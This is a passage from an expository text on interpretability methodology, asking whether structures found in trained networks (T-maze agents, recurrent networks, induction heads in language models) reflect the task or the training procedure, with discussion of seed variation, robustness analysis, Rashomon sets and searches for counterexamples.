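| DQN | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| DDQN | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| C51 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Rainbow | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| VSARSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| VQN | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| PPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Random choice | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The table shows that agents can play a game well and still choose different actions. C51, DQN and DDQN performed best in Space Invaders. The DQN agents had an R of 0.47 on unaltered states, but on altered states they agreed barely more than if they had chosen at random. In Amidar, Rainbow played best but had an R of only 0.37. Agents can also agree because they have learned very little. After 50,000 frames, DQN agents had an R of almost 1 in every game because they all kept choosing the same default action.

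R should not be compared directly between games, because the random scores differ. An R of 0.5 is close to chance in Breakout but well above it in Amidar. R is also not directly comparable between algorithms. A2C and PPO agents choose their actions with some randomness, so Avery and colleagues drew one action from each agent, calculated R, and averaged over 30 repetitions. By this method, ten identical agents that moved left or right with equal probability would score about 0.72, not 1. Some of the apparent disagreement among A2C and PPO agents may therefore come from randomness within each policy.

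The Space Invaders averages cover 2,640 combinations of state and alteration. They describe these ten agents in detail, but ten new agents trained with the same algorithm could have a different score.

### Different moves, same strategy

Avery and colleagues doubt that agents that choose different actions share a strategy, because high-level strategies could easily differ in subtle ways. This shows that such agents can have different strategies, but not that they rarely share one. For example, two Space Invaders agents might both hide under the nearest shelter when a shot approaches, but one moves at once while the other fires first. R counts their different actions in that state as a disagreement, although both agents end up under the same shelter.

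As with circuits, the answer also depends on how detailed the description is. If every difference in timing counts, the conjecture is close to true by definition. If the description is "hides under shelters", many agents that move differently may fit it. A better test would follow each agent for a few seconds after the alteration and record whether it reached a shelter. Researchers could also give less weight to disagreements that barely affect the expected reward. Until someone does this, a low R is good evidence against the claim that a procedure's agents choose the same actions, but only weak evidence against a claim about their strategies or internal mechanisms.

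Policies that behave identically may still use different mechanisms. Gross and colleagues used a program to check every state each policy could reach, and showed that their 82 successful taxi policies behaved identically throughout the five-job task. But when they ranked the ten input features by how strongly small changes in each affected a network's output, the rankings differed between policies.

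Five policies with different feature rankings also behaved differently on longer tasks. When they had to complete seven jobs, one policy always succeeded, another succeeded 94% of the time, a third 18% of the time, and two never did. So policies that behave the same way on one task can behave differently on another. The test doesn't show that feature rankings predict which policies will diverge, because it included no policies with matching rankings for comparison.

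### How explanations vary between training runs

The same problem affects explanations of language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, notes that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it would appear with another seed. In one example, the attention heads most responsible for choosing between a word's meanings are in different layers in different runs.

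In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained a French language model many times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, and scored how much each word contributed to a prediction. Models with similar accuracy gave different explanations for the same article, even when they made the same prediction. Bogaert and colleagues conclude that researchers should describe the distribution of explanations instead of presenting only one model's explanation. A simpler model based on linguistic features always gave the same explanation but was less accurate.

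Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied when this variation is greatest. They trained 200 models for each dataset, kept a subset whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and used only texts that all of them classified alike. Their results therefore cover only cases where the models already agreed on the classification. They measured stability by correlating each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others.

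When the name "John" identified one class and "James" the other, the correlation with the average explanation was close to 1. In a second dataset, the absence of "John" identified one class, so those texts had no single word to highlight, and the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. This figure overstates how alike the explanations are, because averaging removes much of the random variation. If each explanation is a common part plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to only about 0.5 between the explanations of two individual models. In real texts, explanations were more stable when models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than when they distinguished news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies.

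Here too, coarser descriptions tend to agree more across training runs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) trained delivery-routing networks with four seeds for each type of network. Any two runs agreed about half the time on which individual stop mattered most to a decision, but about 63% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of network, on which family of features mattered most. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that in image classifiers, single saliency maps can vary with the seed, but correlations calculated over many maps remain stable. Some specific components are also consistent, such as the previous-token heads that Trott found developing at similar times across Pythia seeds.

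Researchers can attribute variation to training randomness only if they hold everything else fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measures how often retraining reverses the order of importance of two input features. It found that 37% of feature pairs were unstable when each of 50 models had its own train-test split, compared with 23% when all 50 used the same split.

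## Varying the architecture, the training and the task

To tell whether a pattern comes from the task or the training procedure, a researcher has to train models under conditions that should make the pattern rare if the procedure causes it.

### Ten more seeds or one different model

Suppose ten competent T-maze agents all hold the light in a single hidden unit. According to the task hypothesis, every competent agent must have such a unit. According to the procedure hypothesis, the task allows other solutions, but this training procedure yields such a unit in 90% of competent agents. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. The task hypothesis predicts ten agreeing agents with certainty, and the procedure hypothesis predicts them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The odds in favour of the task hypothesis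 therefore rise by a factor of

1 / 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.9.

A researcher who started with even odds should now give the task hypothesis a probability of 74%.

Suppose that all ten agents have gated units, which learn when to keep their value and when to overwrite it. Gates could plausibly produce the pattern because they help a single unit hold a value for a long time. If the procedure hypothesis attributes the pattern to the gates, it might predict the unit in only 20% of competent agents without them. A single ungated agent that has the unit then raises the odds by 1/0.2, or fivefold. The researcher would have to train 16 more agents with the original procedure to raise them as much. If gates produce the pattern every time instead of 90% of the time, no number of gated agents will change the odds, but the ungated agent will still raise them fivefold.

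The strength of the evidence depends on how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ, not on how different the models look. Suppose we double the number of hidden units and the procedure hypothesis still predicts the pattern in 90% of agents. Finding the pattern in one such agent then raises the odds of the claim about the whole task by a factor of only 1.1, even though the change in the model may seem large.

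The fivefold figure depends on the 20% estimate. If the researcher knows only that the rate without gates lies between 20% and 60%, the factor lies between 5 and 1.7. If the test also finds a unit in 10% of the agents that lack one, the procedure hypothesis with the original 20% rate predicts a positive result in 28% of ungated agents, and the factor falls to 3.6. A second ungated agent may add little evidence. If ungated agents either all have the unit or all lack it, and the 20% expresses uncertainty about which, the first agent provides all the evidence.

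A competent ungated agent without the unit would refute the task hypothesis. If the original procedure strongly favours the pattern, it is unlikely to produce such a counterexample.

### Agreement among models that share assumptions

Philosophers of science have studied this kind of reasoning as robustness analysis. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins asked how to tell whether a result depends on the essentials of a model or on its simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they all lead to a similar result, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". A standard example is the Volterra principle, that a poison which kills both predators and prey will tend to increase the number of prey. Many predator-prey models imply it, although each is unrealistic in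 its own way.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models that share an assumption are not independent, so they may agree because of that assumption and not because the result is true. According to Bycroft's *Going Outside the Model* (2010), they concluded that robustness lacked a proper definition. Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that robustness analysis identifies "robust theorems", which have some degree of confirmation even without direct empirical evidence. One example is the Volterra principle, a conditional claim that if predators and prey affect each other in a certain way, a general poison favours the prey. Agreement among networks supports a similar conditional claim, whose "if" clause has to list everything the networks share.

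Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), accepts that sources of evidence are rarely independent but denies that they need to be. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water and first suspected that the motion was peculiar to that pollen, but he then found it in the pollen of other plants. He also found it in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. These experiments shared most of their features, so a positive result in water made one in ethanol more likely. They were still diverse in the sense Schupbach requires, because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. The ungated T-maze agent likewise rules out the hypothesis about gates.

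Trained networks have an advantage over the models Levins discussed. A predator-prey model represents an ecosystem, so agreement among such models is not an observation of any ecosystem. A trained T-maze agent is one of the solvers that the claim covers, so testing each new agent is an experiment, as testing each new powder was for Brown. This difference matters because Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreement is among models. However, Orzack and Sober's objection applies fully when someone uses artificial networks to draw conclusions about brains.

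Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in *Robustness analysis* that the method is also useful when a result turns out not to be robust. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, the mesosome. Biologists concluded that it was an artefact after finding that its presence depended on how they had prepared the sample.

### What independence would mean for networks

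Two networks are never independent in every respect, because finding a pattern in one usually makes it more likely that the other has it. It is more useful to ask whether a rival to the task hypothesis gives both networks a common reason to have the pattern. Networks of different architectures often share three such reasons. They learn from the same data, so they may all exploit the same accidental regularity, such as a corridor that is always ten squares long. They are trained with the same optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Training may also favour simple solutions. If using one hidden unit is the simplest way to remember the light, many architectures may do so even though the task permits other ways.

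Suppose three explanations are equally plausible at first: the task forces the pattern, the gates favour it, or the optimiser does. The table gives the probability of an agreeing agent under each explanation.

| Agent | Task forces it | Gates favour it | Optimiser favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No gates, same optimiser | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gates, different optimiser | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

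Twelve agreeing agents from the original procedure raise the probability of the task hypothesis from 33% to 64%. Ten such agents plus one from each of the other two rows raise it to 89%. A fourth explanation, equally plausible at first, might be that a bias towards simple solutions produces the pattern in 90% of agents under all three procedures. If this explanation is included, the same varied set of twelve leaves the task hypothesis at only 71%. Most of the remaining probability is on the bias, because none of the variations changed it.

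### Recurrent networks of four architectures

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks in 96 configurations on each of three tasks. The configurations combined four architectures (one plain recurrent and three gated), two activation functions (the nonlinear functions that units apply to their input), three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. Training each configuration with 30 seeds gave 2,880 networks per task.

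In one task, the network receives three streams of occasional pulses, each +1 or −1, and must keep reporting the latest pulse in each stream. In another, it receives a number and must produce a sine wave of the corresponding frequency. In the third, it receives two noisy signals and must add up the one indicated by a cue.

They compared the networks' geometry using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which reduces each network's activity to its main directions and measures how well a linear transformation can align them. To compare dynamics, they looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that hardly change while the input stays constant. In the pulse task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, and unstable ones that steered activity between them. They started each network 100 times near each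 fixed point, recorded where its activity went, and built a graph of the transitions to compare across networks.

The geometry clustered by architecture and by activation function in all three tasks. In the pulse task, the transition graphs were much more alike across architectures than the geometry was. In the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each input frequency, and activity oscillated around it at about that frequency. In the adding task, the fixed points lay roughly along a line that stored the running total. Their arrangement clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture. The plain networks used a single direction of activity to add up the signal, while the gated ones used many. The claim that networks add along a line therefore holds across these architectures, but the claim that they use a single direction holds only for the plain networks.

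SVCCA, the measure used for the geometric comparison, could give a higher similarity score to a trained and an untrained network with the same activation function than to two trained networks with different activation functions. A high score can therefore come from the networks' design rather than from anything they learned.

This is good evidence that no one particular architecture is responsible for the fixed points, but weaker evidence that the task forces them. All the networks learned by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the study did not test whether the optimiser matters. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also discarded pulse-task networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, because their method could not compare graphs of different sizes. These were fewer than 10% of the population, but they are the networks most likely to be exceptions. Some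 may have had the usual fixed points, which the numerical search missed. Others may have solved the task differently, for example by holding a memory in a repeating cycle of activity instead of a resting state.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Researchers can vary the task as well as the network. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed that solutions become more alike as a task becomes harder, which they call the contravariance principle. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins use the principle to explain why networks trained to recognise objects resemble the visual system of primates. They advise neuroscientists to study difficult, realistic tasks instead of simplified versions.

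Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, and they acknowledge that the principle is a tautology. But a smaller set isn't always more uniform. Suppose 90 of the 100 solutions to an easy task use one simple method and the other ten all differ. If a harder version rules out the simple method, the ten remaining solutions are less alike than the original 100. Training also reaches some solutions more often than others. Whether trained networks become more alike on harder tasks is therefore an empirical question.

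Cao and Yamins also describe how a shared cause can produce the same similarities as a demanding task. Related species may all have the same structure because they inherited it, or because development allowed nothing else, even if the task permitted many alternatives. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights may likewise share a structure because of those weights.

### Three measures of how much solutions differ

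Huang, Singh and colleagues tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). The four tasks were remembering pulses, producing sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks in each condition until the error fell below a fixed threshold, then measured degeneracy, which is how much equally good networks differ, at three levels.

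To measure how much the networks' behaviour varied, they doubled the length of the trials or, in the comparison task, the delay, and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis. It combines a network's activity at each moment with its activity at several earlier moments, and fits a matrix A that predicts the next step. The distance between networks X and Y is

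d(X, Y) = min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two networks whose activity evolves by the same rule are close on this measure even if they use different axes.

For weights, they computed

d(W₁, W₂) = min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖,

where W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of recurrent weights and the minimum is over all renumberings P of the hidden units.

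They made tasks harder by adding input and output channels. In the comparison task, they also lengthened the delay or required a second output. A network that remembers three streams of pulses can also remember two, so adding channels makes a task harder in Cao and Yamins's sense. They also varied feature learning, which is how far training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. They varied the number of hidden units too, and added penalties that favour sparse weights, which are mostly zero, or low-rank weights, which confine activity to a few directions.

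| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Sparse or low-rank penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

In all four tasks, the networks' dynamics were more alike when the task was harder. The same effect appeared in networks that predicted a chaotic system, and in gated networks on the one task where Huang and colleagues tried them. The networks still differed, however. Huang and colleagues estimated a noise floor by comparing two halves of a single network's activity, and the distances between networks were on average about ten times larger. The floor was also lower for the hardest version of every task than for the easiest, by about half in the position task. Part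 of the fall in distances may therefore reflect the scale of the measure, and dividing each distance by its floor would show how much.

### How far this supports the principle

The results support the contravariance principle for dynamics but not for weights. The weight result is awkward for the principle because Cao and Yamins describe the spread of solutions in terms of the possible parameter settings, which include the weights. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reply that the theory predicts this result, since different weights can implement the same computation if units are renumbered or rescaled, or if some are redundant or unused. But the weight distance already accounts for renumbering, and the tanh units in these networks can't be rescaled without changing what they compute. Redundant or unused units remain a possible explanation, but the size of the weights could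 also explain the result. Harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, and larger weights produce larger distances even between networks whose relative differences are the same.

Huang and colleagues found more agreement among larger networks when they held the strength of feature learning constant. Without that control, larger networks tend to rely more on their random starting features, which can make their dynamics less alike. The controlled result conflicts with Cao and Yamins's suggestion that another way to constrain solutions is to use smaller networks, just large enough for the task.

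The weight result for larger networks may also be partly an artefact of dividing the distance by the number of weights, which Huang and colleagues did to compare networks of different sizes. For two unrelated matrices with weights of a fixed typical size, the distance grows in proportion to the number of units n, but the number of weights grows as n², so the score falls as networks grow even if they have nothing in common. Pairs of random matrices of each size would provide the missing null comparison.

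The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. When Huang and colleagues compared geometry with SVCCA, the four changes did not have the same consistent effects. They argue that SVCCA ignores how activity unfolds over time, which is how recurrent networks compute. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the dynamical measure, but it limits the finding to dynamics rather than internal representations in general.

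Yamins and Nayebi also offer a mathematical version of the principle, mainly for layered networks. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinearity a network must use to solve it. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the last layers of two networks match up to a linear transformation and a shift, the individual units in earlier layers match too. One condition is that the networks are minimal, which excludes redundant units, so a T-maze agent with two copies of the unit that stores the light would not qualify. Yamins and Nayebi leave open how nearly minimal real networks are, and whether training steers them towards the rare cases that the theorems exclude.

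### Twenty networks that switch rhythm

A task can fix some parts of a solution and leave others free. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026), 20 networks of 100 units each learned to produce four rhythms named after bands of brain waves. From slowest to fastest, these were theta (4 to 7 cycles per second), alpha, beta and gamma (30 to 50 cycles per second). A brief pulse indicated which rhythm to produce. The output was the average activity of all the units, and training rewarded only the right frequencies in that average. Training also set each unit's time constant, which determined how quickly the unit responded.

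In all 20 networks, many units contributed to theta, while a few fast units dominated gamma. When Yamaguti and Nakamura held the fastest 10% of units at their average values, the median power of beta and gamma fell to zero, whereas holding the slowest 10% left 79% of beta and 96% of gamma. The units most active in theta remained largely separate from those active in the other rhythms, but the overlap between the beta and gamma units varied widely, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.92.

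The networks switched from alpha to beta in two ways. In seven networks, the individual units stopped oscillating at the alpha frequency. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at that frequency but out of step with one another, so their oscillations cancelled out in the average. Both methods satisfy the training objective equally well. If these proportions are typical, a researcher who trained three networks would have about a one in three chance of seeing only one of them.

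Yamaguti and Nakamura then changed the initial time constant of 50 milliseconds that all 20 runs had shared. They trained ten networks with a wide range of initial values and ten more that started at 200 milliseconds. One of the networks in the first group failed to learn the task. The link between fast units and fast rhythms was again strongest for gamma and weakest for theta, so the original starting value did not produce it. The architecture is a more plausible source, because a unit with a long time constant smooths out rapid changes and is therefore poorly suited to producing a fast rhythm. The cancelling method also depends on the architecture, since it needs an output that averages all the units. Testing whether the task itself requires fast units would require training networks built from a different kind of unit.

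### Choosing what to change

These studies suggest choosing variations by listing everything that all the runs share, then changing each item that could produce the pattern by itself. Part of the list for the ten T-maze agents might look like this.

| What all ten agents share | How it could produce the pattern | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Gated units | Gates help one unit keep a value. | Train agents without gates. |
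| Gradient-based optimiser | It may reach one-unit solutions first. | Evolve the weights by random changes and selection. |
| Penalty on active units | Using few units costs less. | Remove the penalty. |
| Two possible lights | One bit fits easily into one unit. | Use four lights and four exits. |
| Search for single units | It can't find a memory spread over many. | Also test groups of units. |

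The researcher can then proceed as follows.

1. List the shared items, including the data, the starting weights, the optimiser's settings and the tool that detects the pattern.
2. For each item, estimate how often competent models would show the pattern without it if the task did not require it. Write the estimate down before training.
3. Start with the item that has the lowest estimate, since agreement there raises the odds most. If two changes are equally informative, make the cheaper one first.
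4. Train several seeds under each change, check that they are competent, and report the ones that fail.
5. Change suspected causes together as well as separately. If gates and the penalty can each produce the pattern alone, removing only one of them will leave it in place.
6. Change the task so that the pattern is no longer needed. In the T-maze, the light could appear again at the junction. If most agents still carry a unit that tracks the light down the corridor, something other than the need for memory is producing it.

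Changing the task often means the claim has to be more precise. If the task has four lights, an agent might use one unit with four levels, two units with two levels each, or four separate units. The claim has to specify which of these count as the same pattern.

If a pattern disappears when one part of the procedure changes, it depends on that part, but the claim can still hold for the original procedure. For instance, networks trained on modular addition can learn either of two algorithms, known as the clock and the pizza, so a claim about one algorithm has to specify which networks it covers.

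Some items on the list will be too expensive to change. A team that can't afford to retrain a large language model with another optimiser should name the optimiser in its claim as a condition under which the pattern appears. The list also contains only the causes that someone has thought of, so a researcher who wants to claim that the pattern is necessary has to search for competent models without it.

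## Searching for competent models that lack the pattern

A competent model without the pattern may exist even if ordinary training never produces one. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 plain recurrent networks to reproduce a time interval and sorted their solutions into types. One type was missing from all 400, which puts the 95% upper bound on its frequency in such networks at 0.75%. But the same type was the most common one when they trained GRUs, a gated architecture, on the same task. The bound may well be correct for the plain networks, but it doesn't limit how common the type is in other architectures.

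### Why training misses solutions

In this task, a "Set" pulse follows a "Ready" pulse after 20 to 50 time steps, and the network has to produce a "Go" pulse the same interval after Set. Some networks time both intervals along a single path of activity. Ready starts a countdown from the longest interval, and Set moves the activity back to an earlier point on the path. If Set comes too late, such a network produces Go before Set arrives. Other networks time the two intervals in separate regions of activity. Turner and colleagues ran each network far beyond its training conditions and summarised its behaviour as a graph. Four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 networks.

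A network with only two units shows how training can miss a solution. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 such networks to move from one state to another in a fixed time. Some settled near the target, some circled near it, and some passed through it at the right moment and then faded. Some solutions formed a continuous region in weight space, while others lay in separate regions. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so the starting weights largely determine where it ends. If few starting weights lead to a region, training will rarely find it, however well the networks there perform. A bias towards simple solutions can also make a solution rare across many architectures at once.

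### How much good models can differ in what they rely on

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the problem of many models fitting the same data equally well. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe one event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study the whole set of near-optimal models, known as the Rashomon set:

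R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε}.

Here F is a class of models, L is the expected loss, f_ref is a reference model (ideally the best in F), and ε is a margin above the reference model's loss.

They measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling it, which means replacing its value with the value from another randomly chosen example:

MR(f) = (loss with the feature scrambled) / (loss with the feature intact).

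A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature. Model class reliance is the range of this quantity over the Rashomon set:

[MCR₋(ε), MCR₊(ε)] = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], for f in R(ε).

Suppose a T-maze agent receives a light and a tone. Each indicates the correct side in 95% of episodes, and their errors are independent, so they agree about 90% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the lowest possible error rate is 5%, which at least three rules achieve.

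| Rule | Errors | Errors with the light scrambled | Reliance on the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the light | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Follow the tone | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Turn left unless both indicate right | 5% | 27.5% | 5.5 |

Model class reliance on the light therefore runs from 1 to 10, even with ε = 0. A researcher whose training runs all produced the first rule might conclude that the task requires the light, although the second rule does just as well without it. If the tone were right in only 90% of episodes, the Rashomon set would include the second rule only with a margin ε of at least 0.05.

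If MCR₋ is large, every good model in F relies on the feature, whichever algorithm produced it. This is a necessity claim about an input, but Fisher and colleagues extend the approach to any numerical property of a model. For the hidden unit in the T-maze, the property could be the share of episodes in which swapping the agent's most effective single unit reverses the turn. The necessity claim is then that the minimum of this share over all competent policies is at least 95%.

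Fisher and colleagues can compute or bound the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but doing so for neural networks was still an open problem when they wrote. A search can still bound the minimum from above, because the minimum can be no higher than the score of any competent model the search finds. Failing to find a low-scoring model doesn't prove that the minimum is high, so a search can refute the claim that the pattern is necessary but cannot establish it.

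### Training networks to be unlike earlier ones

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, induce exceptions by penalising similarity. They first train a reference network in the usual way. They then train a second network with the loss

L′ = L + λS,

where L is the task error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S measures how well a linear function of the new network's activity predicts the reference network's activity. Before computing S, they remove the part of the activity that drives the output, because two networks that solve the task must agree there. They can then train a third network with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

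For comparison, they trained 40 networks per task without the penalty, using ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. On each task, these networks all learned essentially the same solution, but training with the penalty produced different ones.

| Task | Usual solution | First alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the latest pulse in each of three streams | A stable fixed point for each of the eight combinations | Oscillating activity, with no stable fixed point for any combination |
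| Add up whichever of two signals a cue selects | Activity moves along a line of fixed points for each cue | Oscillating activity, in which the cue changes the shape of the path |
| Remember an angle during a delay | A ring of persistent states | Rotating activity, in which the direction that encodes the angle also rotates |

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also studied the first two tasks and found the usual fixed points across four architectures. Turner and colleagues also studied the second task and found only differences of degree between networks. The alternative models suggest that this agreement depended on ordinary training and not on the tasks alone.

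The strength of this evidence depends on how well a network must perform to count as competent. The alternative networks for the pulse task had slight but noticeable imperfections in their output, and the usual networks generally did better under conditions like those in training, so a strict enough threshold might exclude the alternatives. However, in the angle task, the first alternative did significantly better than the usual networks when noise and memory load were both high, and significantly worse when memory load was low.

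A network can also evade a similarity penalty while keeping the reference solution. It could hold a copy of that solution in a few dimensions of its activity and fill the others with irrelevant noise. Qian and Pehlevan show that several common similarity measures would then fall almost to zero, including one that uses the reference network to predict the new one. Using the new network to predict the reference avoids this problem, because the copy still predicts the reference perfectly. They also examined the networks' fixed points and dynamics, which the penalty didn't target directly.

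### Persistent memories and quiet ones

Researchers can also find exceptions by changing which properties of a solution they penalize. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a linear network that receives a number in a brief pulse and has to report it after a delay τ. Many networks can do this perfectly, and the paper compares them by the size of their weights, their total activity and their sensitivity to noise.

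The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in a single persistent direction of activity. Ordinary training from small starting weights finds a similar solution. If the penalty is on activity instead, the best solutions resemble a chain, in which the signal passes through many directions and grows on the way. The network stays almost inactive until the answer is due. In networks with nonlinear units, precisely timed bursts of activity similarly replaced solutions that relied on stable fixed points as the penalty shifted from weights to activity.

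Quiet solutions are more sensitive to noise. If E_x is the total activity and E_q is the sensitivity of the output to noise, every linear solution satisfies

E_x · E_q ≥ τ².

Halving the activity of a network at this limit therefore at least doubles its sensitivity to noise. Requiring competent models to perform well on noisy trials rules out the solutions with the lowest activity, so the claim should specify how much noise a competent model must tolerate.

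A T-maze agent could use a similar chain, in which each unit holds the light for one step and then passes it to the next, so that no unit stores it along the whole corridor. A swap test performed only halfway down would miss this exception, because the unit holding the light at that point would pass. To find the exception, a researcher has to test each unit at several points.

### Retraining a language model against copying

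*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argued that induction heads play a major role in language models' general ability to learn from examples in a prompt, as well as in literal copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by removing the incentive to form such heads. During training, they ignored a model's errors on the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what came next.

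They compared two models with a billion weights each. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 attention heads scored above 80% on a test for the attention pattern of induction heads, while only one did in the retrained model. The retrained model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. But on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo", it averaged 19.5%, against the ordinary model's 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the retrained model scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

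The drop in copying could have come from training on fewer tokens, so Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model (93.7%) and far above the model trained against copying (13.3%).

The result is good evidence that this kind of learning does not need many strong induction heads. It doesn't show that a model can learn this way without any, because one strong head remained. The retrained model is also not a competent predictor of ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, its loss on validation text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that good text prediction requires induction heads.

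A stricter version also ignored tokens that the model could predict by copying from similar tokens, and excluded 52.5% of the training tokens. It weakened copying further, but it performed worse than the ordinary model on most of the standard tests that showed a significant difference. This result is hard to interpret because the stricter rule probably also removed useful training signal unrelated to copying.

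Removing the need for a pattern may just move its function elsewhere. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying text. In models with 1.7 billion weights, the rest of the network formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copying improved. This contradicts the claim that good copying requires many induction heads, but not the claim that some part of the model has to copy.

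### How to search for an exception

Removing a pattern from a finished model is not a sufficient test, because the rest of the model learned to work with it. In the example with the light and the tone, scrambling the light ruins an agent that follows it. Retraining without the light gives an agent that follows the tone and makes no more errors. The search therefore has to involve new training:

1. Fix the threshold of competence and the test for the pattern in advance, including the noise and the length of the episodes.
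2. Add a penalty on the pattern to the training loss, and increase it until the pattern disappears or performance falls below the threshold. Alternatively, remove the parts that could form the pattern and train from scratch.
3. Train a control model with an equally severe restriction that has nothing to do with the pattern.
4. Test the competent models with a measure that the penalty did not use.
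5. If the pattern has gone, find out what does its job now.

Step 4 matters even for a single hidden unit. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the difference between the unit's values after a left light and after a right light. The network can make this difference tiny and amplify it at the junction. The penalty is then close to zero, even though the unit still stores which side the light was on and passes the swap test.

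### A corridor wide enough to walk along either wall

In the T-maze, a researcher can prevent the pattern from forming by training agents without internal memory. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, note that such an agent can succeed by approaching a light on one side of the corridor and then following the nearby wall. They call this solution optimal, so it is a competent policy without a hidden unit that stores the light.

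Their own experiments used a harder maze with two successive junctions and four destinations. Two green lights in the first corridor indicated the route. They evolved the robots' networks by random mutation and selection, repeating the process ten times for each of three designs. The best robot without memory reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials, above the 25% expected from guessing but below the 80% threshold used for the T-maze agents. The best robots from the two designs with different kinds of memory reached 92.8% and 96.3%.

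Pezzulo and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Making the Environment an Informative Place* that the lights made a memoryless robot move to a particular position across the corridor. The robot roughly kept that position as it travelled, and the position determined which way it turned. Carvalho and Nolfi confirmed this by moving robots to positions and orientations that normally led to a different destination, which amounts to a swap test on the robot's location. The best memoryless robot, and the best robot whose memory units had no connections to one another, went to the new destination in 98% of cases. The best robot with connected memory units returned to its original route in 60% of cases, so it used both its position and its internal memory.

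These robots refute the claim that every competent T-maze agent stores the light signal in a hidden unit. At best, the claim holds only for narrow corridors. In the standard version in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, the agent has no sideways position to observe, so it cannot use that position to remember the signal.

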